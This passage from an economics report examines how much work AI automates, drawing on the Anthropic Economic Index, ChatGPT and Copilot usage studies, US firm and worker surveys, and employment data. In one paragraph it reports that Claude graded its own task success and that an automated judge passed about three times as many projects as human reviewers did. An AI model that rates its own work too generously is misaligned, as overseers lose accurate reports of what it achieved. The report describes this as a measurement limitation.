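In other ways the index overstates what AI can do. The researchers went back to the freelancers when a brief was unclear or a file was missing, so AI got complete instructions. They also removed projects that needed a conversation and told the agents not to ask questions. Real clients constantly ask for changes after seeing a draft, such as a thinner band on the ring, and they pay freelancers partly to make those changes. The index doesn't test this. An evaluator with 20 minutes may also miss a wrong dimension in a plan that a builder would discover later.

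Brand and Burnham point out that complete briefs distort the estimate less for freelance work than for office work, because freelancers usually know little about a client's business anyway. An employee's projects depend on colleagues, company policy and things that nobody has written down. For self-contained freelance projects like these, 15.8 percent is a reasonable estimate of the share Fable 5 could take over completely, and if anything it is low for models released since. The share is probably lower for projects inside a company that involve the same kinds of files.

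## What records of AI use show

AI automates work only when people give it tasks, and tests cannot show which tasks people give it. Anthropic has tried to measure this from people's conversations with Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index, published since February 2025. Its best-known result is that automation makes up about half of these conversations, which is different from the share of work AI has automated.

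### From a conversation to a task

The first report, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, set out the method:

1. Take a sample. The researchers matched tasks using a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from December 2024 and January 2025. They included free and Pro accounts and left out business customers.
2. Have Claude label the conversations. A system called Clio puts questions about each transcript to Claude and gives the researchers only totals. A task appears in the results only if it came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.
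3. Match each conversation to the O*NET task that fits it best. Claude works down a tree from broad categories to narrow ones.
4. Classify how the user and Claude divided the work, using five patterns of interaction.

A request to find unusual clauses in a lease would probably count as a lawyer's or paralegal's task, but the user could be a lawyer, a student or a tenant. Handa and colleagues note that nutrition questions come from both dietitians and people on diets, and that Claude may explain how to make a basic omelette without anyone involved having a chef's skills. The index therefore shows which kinds of task come up, but not whether the people who do them for a living use AI.

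The five patterns fall into two groups:

| Pattern | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a task, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Putting technical notes into a standard format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task, and the user reports what happened | Fixing a script while the user pastes in each new error |
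| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine something together | Drafting a marketing plan, then adding figures to it |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for information or an explanation | Explaining how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check finished work | Looking for mistakes in a database query |

These groups only loosely match the economic meanings of automation and augmentation. A programmer who spends an afternoon running code and pasting errors back into the chat counts as automating. So does someone who has Claude write a report and then rewrites most of it in a word processor, which is why Handa and colleagues thought the true share of augmentation might be higher than they measured. Some automation is also counted as augmentation, as when a user asks for 13 changes to a blog post without writing a word of it.

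A task can also count as automated in this sense when it requires little judgement from the AI. Translating a paragraph, for example, is a directive task but leaves Claude few decisions to make. Anthropic (2026) has therefore rated autonomy separately, on a scale from 1 to 5, since its January 2026 report.

### How the figures moved

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added data on use through the programming interface, or API, which companies use to connect Claude to their own software. The figures below come from that report and the January and March 2026 reports (Anthropic, 2026). Computing tasks are those of computer and mathematical occupations, mostly coding.

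| Data from | Automation, Claude.ai | Automation, API | Computing tasks, Claude.ai | Ten commonest tasks, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 41 percent | – | 37 percent | 21 percent |
| August 2025 | 49 percent | 77 percent | 36 percent | 23 percent |
| November 2025 | 45 percent | about 75 percent | 34 percent | 24 percent |
| February 2026 | – | – | 35 percent | 19 percent |

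For the earliest period, Handa and colleagues reported an automation share of 43 percent instead of 41, probably because they left out conversations that fit none of the five patterns.

The rise to 49 percent attracted attention because automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 percent. But Appel and colleagues had switched to a newer Claude model to label the conversations. When they relabelled the August data with the older model, they got 45 percent. About half of the apparent rise since the first report therefore depends on which model labels the conversations.

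In November, automation on Claude.ai fell back to 45 percent and augmentation rose to 52 percent. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and memory encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. That may be right, but Anthropic had changed the labelling model again, and the four-point fall is no larger than the difference between labelling models in August. The November sample also included subscribers to the expensive Max plan, whom the August sample left out. Augmentation rose slightly again in February. Together, the reports support only a modest increase in automation on Claude.ai during 2025.

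The API figures are harder to interpret because each record contains only one request and its response, with nothing linking it to earlier requests. A record may come from the middle of a long session, so the data mostly omit the back-and-forth that would mark a conversation on Claude.ai as augmentation. Claude Code also sends its requests through the API and splits a piece of coding into many small ones. The index labels these as separate tasks, so an hour of one programmer's work could count for more than processing a company's weekly batch of invoices.

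By February, Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic, and the automation share of that traffic had fallen sharply. A change in the mix of traffic could have caused this fall even if no company had taken work back from AI, because the sample does not track a fixed panel of businesses.

On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 percent of conversations in November to 19 percent in February, partly because coding had moved to the API. The rest of the drop came from users with other interests. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent, while coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, partly because some students were on winter break.

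Each of these samples covered about a week, and usage varies from week to week. Anthropic switched to continuous sampling in its June 2026 report and found that American tax questions were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. That report also combined ordinary chats with Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks, so its results do not continue the earlier Claude.ai series. The report focuses on what people get from their conversations and what they expect from AI.

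The same work can look very different in records of chat or Cowork than in records of Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, whereas the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. On average, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on the autonomy scale, and about two thirds of that difference is due to people delegating more on the same kinds of task. If people move from chat to agents, a data series that covers only chat will miss much of the growth in delegation.

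### Occupations with a quarter of their tasks covered

Handa and colleagues found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of occupations. They used it for at least half of the tasks in 11 percent of occupations, and at least three quarters in 4 percent. For physical therapists, the share was a quarter of tasks, which included research and patient education but not treating patients.

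By the January 2026 report, the 36 percent had risen to 49 percent. But the new figure combines all the reports so far, and a task stays on the list once it has appeared, so the figure can only go up. Some of the increase would have happened even if people's habits had stayed the same, because more samples include more rare tasks. In March the figure was still about 49 percent, because nearly every task in the new sample had already appeared in an earlier one.

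A task also needs only 15 conversations in a sample of a million to count, and none of them has to come from a person in the occupation. Such a cutoff can greatly affect estimates of productivity. Counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations, Anthropic estimated that AI as people used it in late 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The estimate rose to about 5 points when Anthropic used the same conversations but counted every task with at least 15.

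### Success, as judged by Claude

The January report also introduced a success rate. Claude read each transcript and judged whether it had completed the task. It judged itself successful in 67 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 49 percent of API records.

On the API, the success rate fell from about 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45 percent for those of five hours or more. The trend line crosses 50 percent at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the decline is slower, and the trend line would not reach 50 percent until about 19 hours. Users there can correct Claude along the way and split a long task into short ones. They also often avoid tasks they know Claude is bad at, so the success rate for the tasks they try is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of their work.

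Another limitation is that Claude graded its own work. Anthropic compared Claude's judgements with a researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts that users had submitted with feedback, and on internal and synthetic data for the API. It regards the results as directionally accurate but not exact. Transcripts don't show bugs that users find later. AI graders have also been too lenient elsewhere. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. On the API, Claude may instead underestimate success, because a request from the middle of a debugging session can look like a failure even if the session ends well.

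The success rate also varies with how long people have been users. In the February data, people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was still about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor results may have left. Either way, many new users joining could lower the success rate even while the models were improving.

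Anthropic used the success rates to calculate what it calls effective AI coverage, the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

$$\text{effective coverage} = \sum_i h_i \, s_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the share of working time that task $i$ takes, and $s_i$ is Claude's success rate on it, or zero if the task does not appear in the records. The time shares combine Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with O*NET's data on how often workers do them.

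Weighting tasks by how long they take and how often Claude succeeds at them changes the ranking of occupations considerably. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the records, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their day. Claude usually succeeds at it, so the occupation has one of the highest scores. Microbiologists score lower than a count of tasks would suggest, because the half of their tasks that appear don't include the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

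Effective coverage estimates the feasible share better than counting tasks does, but it assumes that success in a conversation means success at the task. Anthropic itself doubts this for teachers, because a conversation that Clio matches to giving a lecture does not obviously shorten the lecture.

### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined the usage records with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues in a score called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if the ratings class it as exposed, with or without added software, and if people use Claude for it at work often enough. Automated use then gets full weight and assistive use half. The score for an occupation amounts to

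$$\text{observed exposure} = \sum_i w_i \, c_i \, \frac{1 + g_i}{2}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the occupation's time spent on task $i$, $c_i$ is 1 for a covered task and 0 for any other, and $g_i$ is the share of the task's recorded use that is automated. Suppose a clerk spends 40 percent of the week on data entry and nothing else the clerk does is covered. If three quarters of the recorded use for data entry is automated, the clerk's score is 0.4 times 0.875, or 35 percent.

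This calculation doesn't account for how many forms clerks still type themselves. Their score would be 35 percent whether AI handled nearly all of them or one in a hundred, as long as there was enough use to pass the threshold. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75 percent, which means that most of their time goes to kinds of task for which people use Claude at work, not that Claude does three quarters of the programming.

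Averages across occupations are much lower. Korinek and colleagues report 0.22 for cognitive occupations, 0.01 for all others and 0.14 for the whole economy. Their model starts from the 0.14 figure. About 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Observed exposure in computing jobs is only about a third, compared with 94 percent in the ratings. The ratings for office and administrative jobs are 90 percent.

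Korinek and colleagues call the 0.14 estimate conservative because assistive use gets half weight, tasks for which AI is rarely used count as zero, and the data come from late 2025. The estimate also leaves out every other company's AI. Adding ChatGPT's records could bring more tasks over the threshold and could remove few, if any.

The half weight for assistive use can be roughly undone. If half the use of every covered task were automated, each task would have a weight of 0.75, and a score of 14 percent would mean that covered tasks take up about 19 percent of working time. The 19 percent is the better starting point for multiplying by a delegation share later, because the 14 percent already discounts assistive use.

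Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that their method required judgement at every step, including how much use is significant and how much to discount assistive use. They tried many alternatives, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed. That is reassuring for a study that compares more exposed workers with less exposed ones. But a takeoff model depends on the size of the scores, and a stricter threshold could halve every score without changing the ranking.

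### Half of use is not half of work

Estimating the share of work that AI automates from records of conversations also requires knowing how much work people do without AI. Suppose the staff of a small firm complete 1,000 pieces of work of similar length in a week and have 100 conversations with Claude. Fifty conversations are about personal matters such as recipes and holidays, and the other 50 are each about one piece of work. Claude completes the task by itself in half the conversations of each kind.

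| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use that is automation | 50 of 100 conversations | 50 percent |
| Share of work done with AI | 50 of 1,000 pieces | 5 percent |
| Automated share | 25 of 1,000 pieces | 2.5 percent |

This firm's headline figure would be that half of its AI use is automation, which is twenty times the share of its work that AI carries out. The mix of conversations is realistic, since 46 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were about work.

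The two figures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the staff use Claude twice as much the next month, but only 45 percent of that use is automation. Claude now completes 45 pieces of work by itself, and the automated share of their work has risen from 2.5 to 4.5 percent. The fall in automation's share of use on Claude.ai between August and November 2025 is therefore compatible with a large rise in the amount of work automated. Whether such a rise occurred can't be determined from the index, because it reports shares of use, not how much work people did in total.

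Conversations also involve tasks of different lengths. If the 25 automated pieces were ten-minute jobs and all the others took an hour, AI would be doing about 0.4 percent of the firm's hours. Claude estimated that a professional without AI would need 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task and 1.7 hours for the average API task, which suggests that the API, the more automated product, handles shorter tasks on average.

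The figure of one half can properly be used as a rough delegation share. Korinek and colleagues use it this way in their mildest scenario, where they apply it only to the work that people do with AI. Even for that purpose, a modeller should prefer work conversations to all conversations and weight them by time.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

Claude's users are unusually interested in programming, so records of their use differ greatly from those of other assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI and several universities, used language models to classify messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. Only about 4 percent concerned programming, whereas computing tasks made up more than a third of conversations on Claude.ai in the same year. More than 70 percent of the ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work. Writing was the most common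 use at work, and most writing requests were to edit or translate text that the user supplied.

That study divides messages into asking, doing and expressing. "Doing" covers requests for something the user can take away, such as an email or code, and accounts for about 40 percent of all messages and more than half of work messages. These figures look similar to Anthropic's automation shares but measure something different. Going through ten drafts of a letter with the chatbot counts as "doing" in OpenAI's scheme but as augmentation in Anthropic's.

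*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, classified the user's goal separately from what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but Copilot is teaching a person to use it. In 40 percent of conversations, the work activities in the user's goal did not overlap with those Copilot performed. Anthropic matches each conversation to a single task, so it cannot make this distinction. Claude may have only given advice on some of the tasks Anthropic records people doing with it.

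Estimating the mix of AI use from Claude data alone would overstate the share that goes to software. ChatGPT data better reflect what the general public does with AI, but data from consumer accounts exclude companies' own systems, where delegation is probably most common. Anthropic's API data cover some of those systems, but only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly.

### After the conversation ends

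None of these records show what people do with the results. A user may paste Claude's code into a product without reading it, check every fact in its summary against other sources, or take one idea from a draft and delete the rest. Handa and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, even though the share of work automated differs greatly between them.

The June report comes a little closer to measuring automation by recording what each conversation produces. Explanations were the most common result in chat and Cowork, at 17 percent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Among work conversations, 20 percent produced a document or report and 7 percent an email draft. A finished report could replace hours of someone's work, but an explanation usually leaves the person to do the work. Even so, nobody knows how many of the reports reached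 a client or manager as Claude wrote them.

Some of this output also replaces no human work. In the November data, Claude classified 82 percent of software requests as tasks that users could have completed without it. The other 18 percent replaced human work only if a colleague would otherwise have done them, and any that nobody would have done should count as extra output.

### What Claude users say about their own jobs

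In April 2026, Anthropic began inviting a random sample of Claude users to take a survey and linking their answers to their recent use. Excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions left about 9,700 people. They estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, today and a year ahead, by choosing from five bands between "almost none" and "nearly all". Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for a year ahead than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

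These answers are estimates of the feasible share from people who know their jobs far better than the raters who worked from O*NET descriptions. Across occupations, they tended to be higher where the 2023 ratings and observed exposure were higher. They were generally below the ratings and above observed exposure, which is plausible because the ratings include anything AI could speed up, while observed exposure counts only tasks people already use Claude for.

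The people who answered are very unlike the workforce, however:

| Group | Share of respondents | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical jobs | about 30 percent | 4 percent |
| Management | 23 percent | 7 percent |

Women made up only 12 percent of respondents. Reweighting by occupation and sex would correct part of the imbalance, but the most important problem would remain, because everyone in the sample uses Claude regularly. The sample excludes, for example, an accountant who tried Claude twice and found it useless. Respondents who delegate more of their sessions to Claude also say that AI can do more of their work. Delegating may have taught them what AI can do, or they may have delegated because they already thought it was capable.

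People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and knowledge of the situation, and experienced workers were more likely to mention building trust and managing people. Beginners may have more automatable jobs, since they often get the routine tasks, or they may not yet have noticed the parts of the job that nobody has written down. Either way, the share that a typical respondent reports is a poor estimate for a typical office worker, and probably too high.

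## How much work AI has taken over in practice

Usage records and surveys of users leave out people and firms that don't use AI. Government agencies and academic economists have surveyed American firms and workers whether or not they use it, and the figures are much smaller for the share of working hours than for the share of firms using AI. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI. By spring 2026, workers were using it for about 6 percent of their hours and estimated that it saved them about 2 percent of their hours.

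### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey gives nationally representative results every two weeks, and from November 2025 to January 2026 it included detailed questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyses the answers and reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. The share rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, it is 50 to 60 percent.

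Comparing current figures with earlier ones is risky because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about any business function. A bakery that used AI only for its advertisements could have answered no in September and yes in December. Use has grown little under the new wording. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December to 3 May 2026, although firms answering the detailed questions had expected 22 percent within six months.

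A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little. Of the firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer functions, and 66 percent use it only to augment what people do. So at most about 6 percent of all firms have AI replacing people on any task.

### From workers to hours

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers directly, in an online survey of about 5,000 American adults each quarter. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their results for the second quarter of 2026, which complete the sequence:

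| Measure | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 18 percent | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 32 percent | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2 percent | Spring 2026 |
| Working hours in which people used it | 6.3 percent | Spring 2026 |
| Working hours it saved | 2.2 percent | Spring 2026 |

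If users work average hours, they spend about 16 percent of their time with AI and save about 5.5 percent, or roughly two hours in a 40-hour week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports consistent results from a separate household survey, in which about a third of those who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. They used it most often to look for information or technical help.

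The last two rows of the table also show how much AI speeds up the work people use it for. Out of every 100 hours, people spend 6.3 using AI and do work that would otherwise have taken 8.5, a saving of about a quarter. This is less than the 2023 raters required, since they called a task exposed only if AI could halve the time.

Workers report more AI use than their employers do. In response to the Census Bureau's detailed questions, firms employing 41 percent of workers said their workers used AI for work tasks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 percent of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Both figures could be right only if nearly every worker at those firms used AI. More likely, some managers don't know what their staff do with chatbots. People who join online survey panels may also be keener on AI than others,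 but a Gallup poll of more than 22,000 workers that autumn found similar results. Nearly half used AI at work at least a few times a year, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and 12 percent daily (Fortune 2026).

### What the hours leave out

All the figures for hours are rough because they come from people's memories and guesses. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) asked users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The choices run from less than one hour to more than four, so a programmer whose coding agent did thirty hours of work in a week would give the same answer as a manager who saved five. Respondents also choose from ranges to report time spent with AI, and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals that their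 answers allow.

The surveys also miss AI that works without a user. If a company's AI system answers customers' calls by itself, no worker reports using it, and anyone who lost a job to it is no longer counted among the employed respondents. The omission is probably still small, since only 2 percent of firms in the Census survey said AI had reduced their employment. It will grow as more AI works unattended.

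Even so, the workers' answers are a better basis for estimating the share of work done with AI than the 1.4 percent that Korinek and colleagues assume. The answers cover every company's AI products and count time instead of tasks. The share they give is more than four times as high. Measured by the time the work would have taken without AI, people do about 8 percent of their work with it. The automated share could be higher than that only if AI did a great deal of work unattended, which the surveys miss.

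The share of hours saved has risen slowly, from 1.4 percent in late 2024 to 2.0 percent a year later and 2.2 percent in both of the first two quarters of 2026. In business and financial occupations, it rose from 1.5 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 3.3 percent in the last, then slipped to 3.2 percent, according to Bick and colleagues.

### Which tasks people use AI for

Since August 2025, the same survey has also shown workers up to ten of the most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they do and which they regularly use generative AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call the resulting pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only one occupation in six and for no individual task.

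Ratings of what AI could do predict this use only moderately well. Bick and colleagues found that such ratings explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the set of ratings. Clerical workers use AI less than the ratings suggest, while people in jobs with a lot of autonomy use it more, perhaps because they don't need permission.

The survey also casts doubt on estimates from chat records, including the observed exposure scores behind the 14 percent figure in Korinek and colleagues' model. An O*NET task combines an activity with the job it serves, but a classifier usually can't tell the user's job from a conversation, so it assigns many conversations to a few generic tasks. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "edit written materials or documents", a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers.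 Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in chat records, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

### What has happened to jobs

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) track employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. The firms employed 4.6 million people in the sample when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers sorted occupations by their 2023 exposure ratings and calculated how fast employment grew each year up to April 2026:

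| Occupations | All ages | Ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | +1.1 percent a year | −3.8 percent a year |
| Least exposed fifth | +2.0 percent a year | +2.0 percent a year |

For young workers, the difference compounds to a gap of about 18 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first described the pattern in 2025, and their August 2026 paper, "No Widespread Displacement...", reported a gap of 19 percent. That is large for the people affected but small relative to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the sample, and the most exposed occupations made up 38 percent. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, a 19 percent gap comes to about half a percent of all jobs.

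The Stanford researchers also compared occupations by how people in them use Claude. Young workers' employment fell, or grew more slowly, where a larger share of use was automation. Employment had no clear relationship with the share that was augmentation. We would expect this if AI replaces junior staff when people delegate work to it, but not when it helps them do the work. But an occupation in which hardly anyone uses Claude can still have a high automation share. The occupations with the clearest declines, software development and customer service, may also have shrunk for other reasons.

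Danish data provide a test of whether AI is the cause. In the 2025 version of their study, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, their 2026 version finds the same decline among young workers as in America, whether or not their firms encourage staff to use AI. If AI were replacing those workers, one would expect the firms that encourage its use to have cut the most.

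In the United States, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work could explain the drop in junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found their pattern after controlling for remote work and interest rates. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in a few occupations, but economists haven't settled by how much.

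No clear effect of AI is visible in the economy as a whole. The Stanford lab follows 12 indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the share of income going to capital, which was rising long before language models existed. Productivity shows no break from recent years, but the time savings reported in surveys were too small to make one likely. The share of hours saved rose by less than 0.4 percentage points in the year to spring 2026, so even if workers had put all that time into producing more, productivity growth would have been only about 0.4 points higher.

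### Why employment is a weak gauge

If AI takes over nine of the invented office's 100 weekly hours, the manager could cut nine hours of staff time, have everyone produce more, or let people go home early. Only cutting staff time would lower employment, and the most common choice so far seems to be producing more.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The researchers chose the companies for variety, from law firms to trucking companies, so the results can't stand for the whole economy (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). Interviewees usually said AI was valuable because it increased output, not because it lowered costs. Two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position (Neely, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring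 plan*, 2026). Most of the reduction in hiring came from companies growing without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who quit.

Cuts of this kind take time to appear in employment figures, and some never do. One company reduced the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent started checking documents against the company's approval rules. AI had taken over a whole category of work there, but no current employees had to leave. Many companies also cut back on contractors, often abroad, whom American employment figures don't include.

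Employment can also fall before AI does any work. A company that expects AI to handle customer service next year may stop hiring customer service staff now. An economist who used the drop in employment to measure automation would then overestimate the automated share, whereas growth in output would lead to an underestimate.

In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues' model, AI does 14 percent of cognitive work by itself at the start of 2030, but employment in cognitive occupations falls by only about 4 percent. Almost all of the effects come after 2027, so Korinek and colleagues think the small effects so far are consistent with either possibility, that AI will change the economy modestly or that a much larger change has only just begun.

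### Does low use mean low ability?

If ratings put half of all tasks within AI's reach and people use it for 6 percent of their hours, one explanation is that the ratings are wrong. The argument goes like this:

1. People use tools that do useful work at low cost.
2. AI is cheap, and nearly everyone can get it.
3. People use AI for only a small part of their work.
4. Therefore, AI can't do most of their work.

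The argument is a serious one because people who decline to use AI for a task have looked at their own work, while the raters saw only O*NET descriptions. But each of its premises is only partly true.

Useful tools eventually get used, but they can take decades to spread. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, recalls that electricity took decades to transform factories, and that in 1987 the economist Robert Solow saw computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The computers of 1987 were useful, but companies had to change how they worked before they got much out of them.

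The interviews suggest that AI needs similar changes. Of the nearly 300 uses of AI that the researchers catalogued, the most valuable tended to involve the most reorganisation, such as new roles or different approval processes. AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) quotes an operations director at a hotel services company: "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work." An employee there can draft emails faster with AI but can't discontinue a report that nobody reads.

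AI Founders also gives the number of times people mentioned various obstacles, as counted by The Decoder from Anthropic's chart:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to review | 49 |
| Resistance from employees | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Resistance is weak evidence of what AI can do. Some of it came from reviewers who had to check far more work in the same hours, and some from experts who feared for their jobs. The need for review is harder to interpret. If a company would check a junior employee's work just as closely, a shortage of reviewers is an organisational problem, and AI may well be capable of the work. If experts have to check AI's work because it makes mistakes that a competent junior wouldn't, the obstacle is AI's unreliability, and low use is evidence of low ability. The interviews don't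 show which case applies.

Review rarely wiped out the benefit. About 19 percent of the uses produced no business value, including the roughly 5 percent of all uses in which review took up the time saved. Even people who know AI well can run short of time to review its output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

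The best evidence that workers don't always use AI where it is useful comes from comparing people who do the same work. If they did, nearly everyone would regularly use AI for the tasks it helps with, and hardly anyone would for the rest. Bick and colleagues found many tasks for which a sizeable minority of workers use AI. People who have used AI longer use it for more of their tasks, and so do people whose other tasks suit it well. This suggests that workers have to learn how to use AI before it helps them. Some of the variation could also come from the work itself, because "prepare reports" covers both reports that AI can write and reports that it can't.

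General-purpose chatbots are cheap and available, and about 90 percent of the companies in a survey covered by Axios' *Companies struggle to scale AI tools* (2026) had adopted them. The companies were much slower to connect AI to their existing work. An insurer's chatbot can't settle a claim if it has no access to the claim file, and giving it access takes engineers, security checks and someone willing to take responsibility for its mistakes. One executive at a dinner Peck attended had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought.

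Legal risk can keep companies from using capable AI. According to Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners, companies are stopping AI agent projects when they might be liable for what the agent does. Banks, for example, worry that an agent will use a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Bick and colleagues suspect that privacy and compliance rules also help explain why clerical workers use AI so little. Regulation came up only four times in the interviews, but that is weak evidence that it matters little, since a company that regulation had kept from using AI wouldn't be one of Anthropic's customers.

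Under Davidson's one-year limit, these barriers exclude a task from the feasible share only if removing them would take more than a year. The insurer's task is included if engineers could connect the chatbot to the claim files in a few months. If a bank would need five years to replace its systems first, its task is excluded, however good the AI is.

**People use AI for only a small part of their work today.** But as AI improves, time spent with it becomes a worse measure of how much work it does. Suppose an analyst spends ten hours a week working through reports with a chatbot, and then a better system writes the same reports after half an hour of instructions. The analyst's time with AI has fallen by 95 percent, although AI now does nearly all of the work. The hours saved would rise, but the survey would record them only as "more than 4". This has probably had little effect on the averages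 so far, because time with AI and time saved have risen together, but it could matter a great deal for programmers who use agents.

For most work, low use of AI is weak evidence about what AI can do. The evidence is strongest where workers can start using AI without permission, check the result quickly and keep the time they save. For example, a freelance translator who has tried current models and still translates by hand probably has a good reason. But if a hospital clerk has never had access to a model, the fact that they don't use one is no evidence about what it could do.

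### Why the gap is not all delay

AI also cannot yet do everything the ratings cover, so wider adoption by companies would not be enough to automate all of those tasks. The 2023 ratings count half of all tasks as exposed when AI is combined with added software. If all tasks took equally long and AI halved the time for the exposed ones, it would save 25 percent of working hours. The actual saving is 2.2 percent.

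Non-users account for part of the gap. If everyone used AI as much as current users do, and benefited as much, the saving would rise from 2.2 to 5.5 percent. That is probably too high an estimate, because people whose work suits AI tend to adopt it first. The remaining gap, from 5.5 to 25 percent, is among people who already use AI. They may not have learned to use it for more of their work, or their employers may not have reorganised, but in many cases they have presumably tried it and found that the results weren't good enough.

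Tests of AI's work support this last explanation. The best models complete about one freelance project in six, and a manager would have sent back everything they produced in Epoch AI's trial. Delay can't explain these failures, because the testers gave AI the files, tools and instructions. Many of the rated tasks also may not be worth automating at current prices.

Some companies have tried AI and gained little from it. One law firm built automations that its lawyers hardly used. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says that AI has produced "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside technology. Peck reports that Slok's evidence is flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at S&P 500 companies other than the seven big technology firms. This conclusion is too strong, because a saving of 2 percent of hours could easily be hidden by everything else that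 affects revenue. But the flat figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI could do half the work at those companies if their managers let it.

Companies also choose which work to give AI, and they often start with the easiest. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, describes tools aimed at simple, nearly routine tasks that take workers' time away from more valuable ones. In the Anthropic interviews, 80 percent of about 100 programs that people had built with AI automated chores they used to do by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. Success with these chores doesn't show that AI would do the rest of the job as well.

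Even where delay is the whole explanation, it can last a long time. The share of hours saved has grown by about a third a year since late 2024. At that rate, it would reach 25 percent around the end of 2034. Better AI models or faster reorganisation could bring that date forward by years, but an economic model based on what AI can do, with immediate adoption assumed, would show those savings now.

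## How much of AI development is already automated

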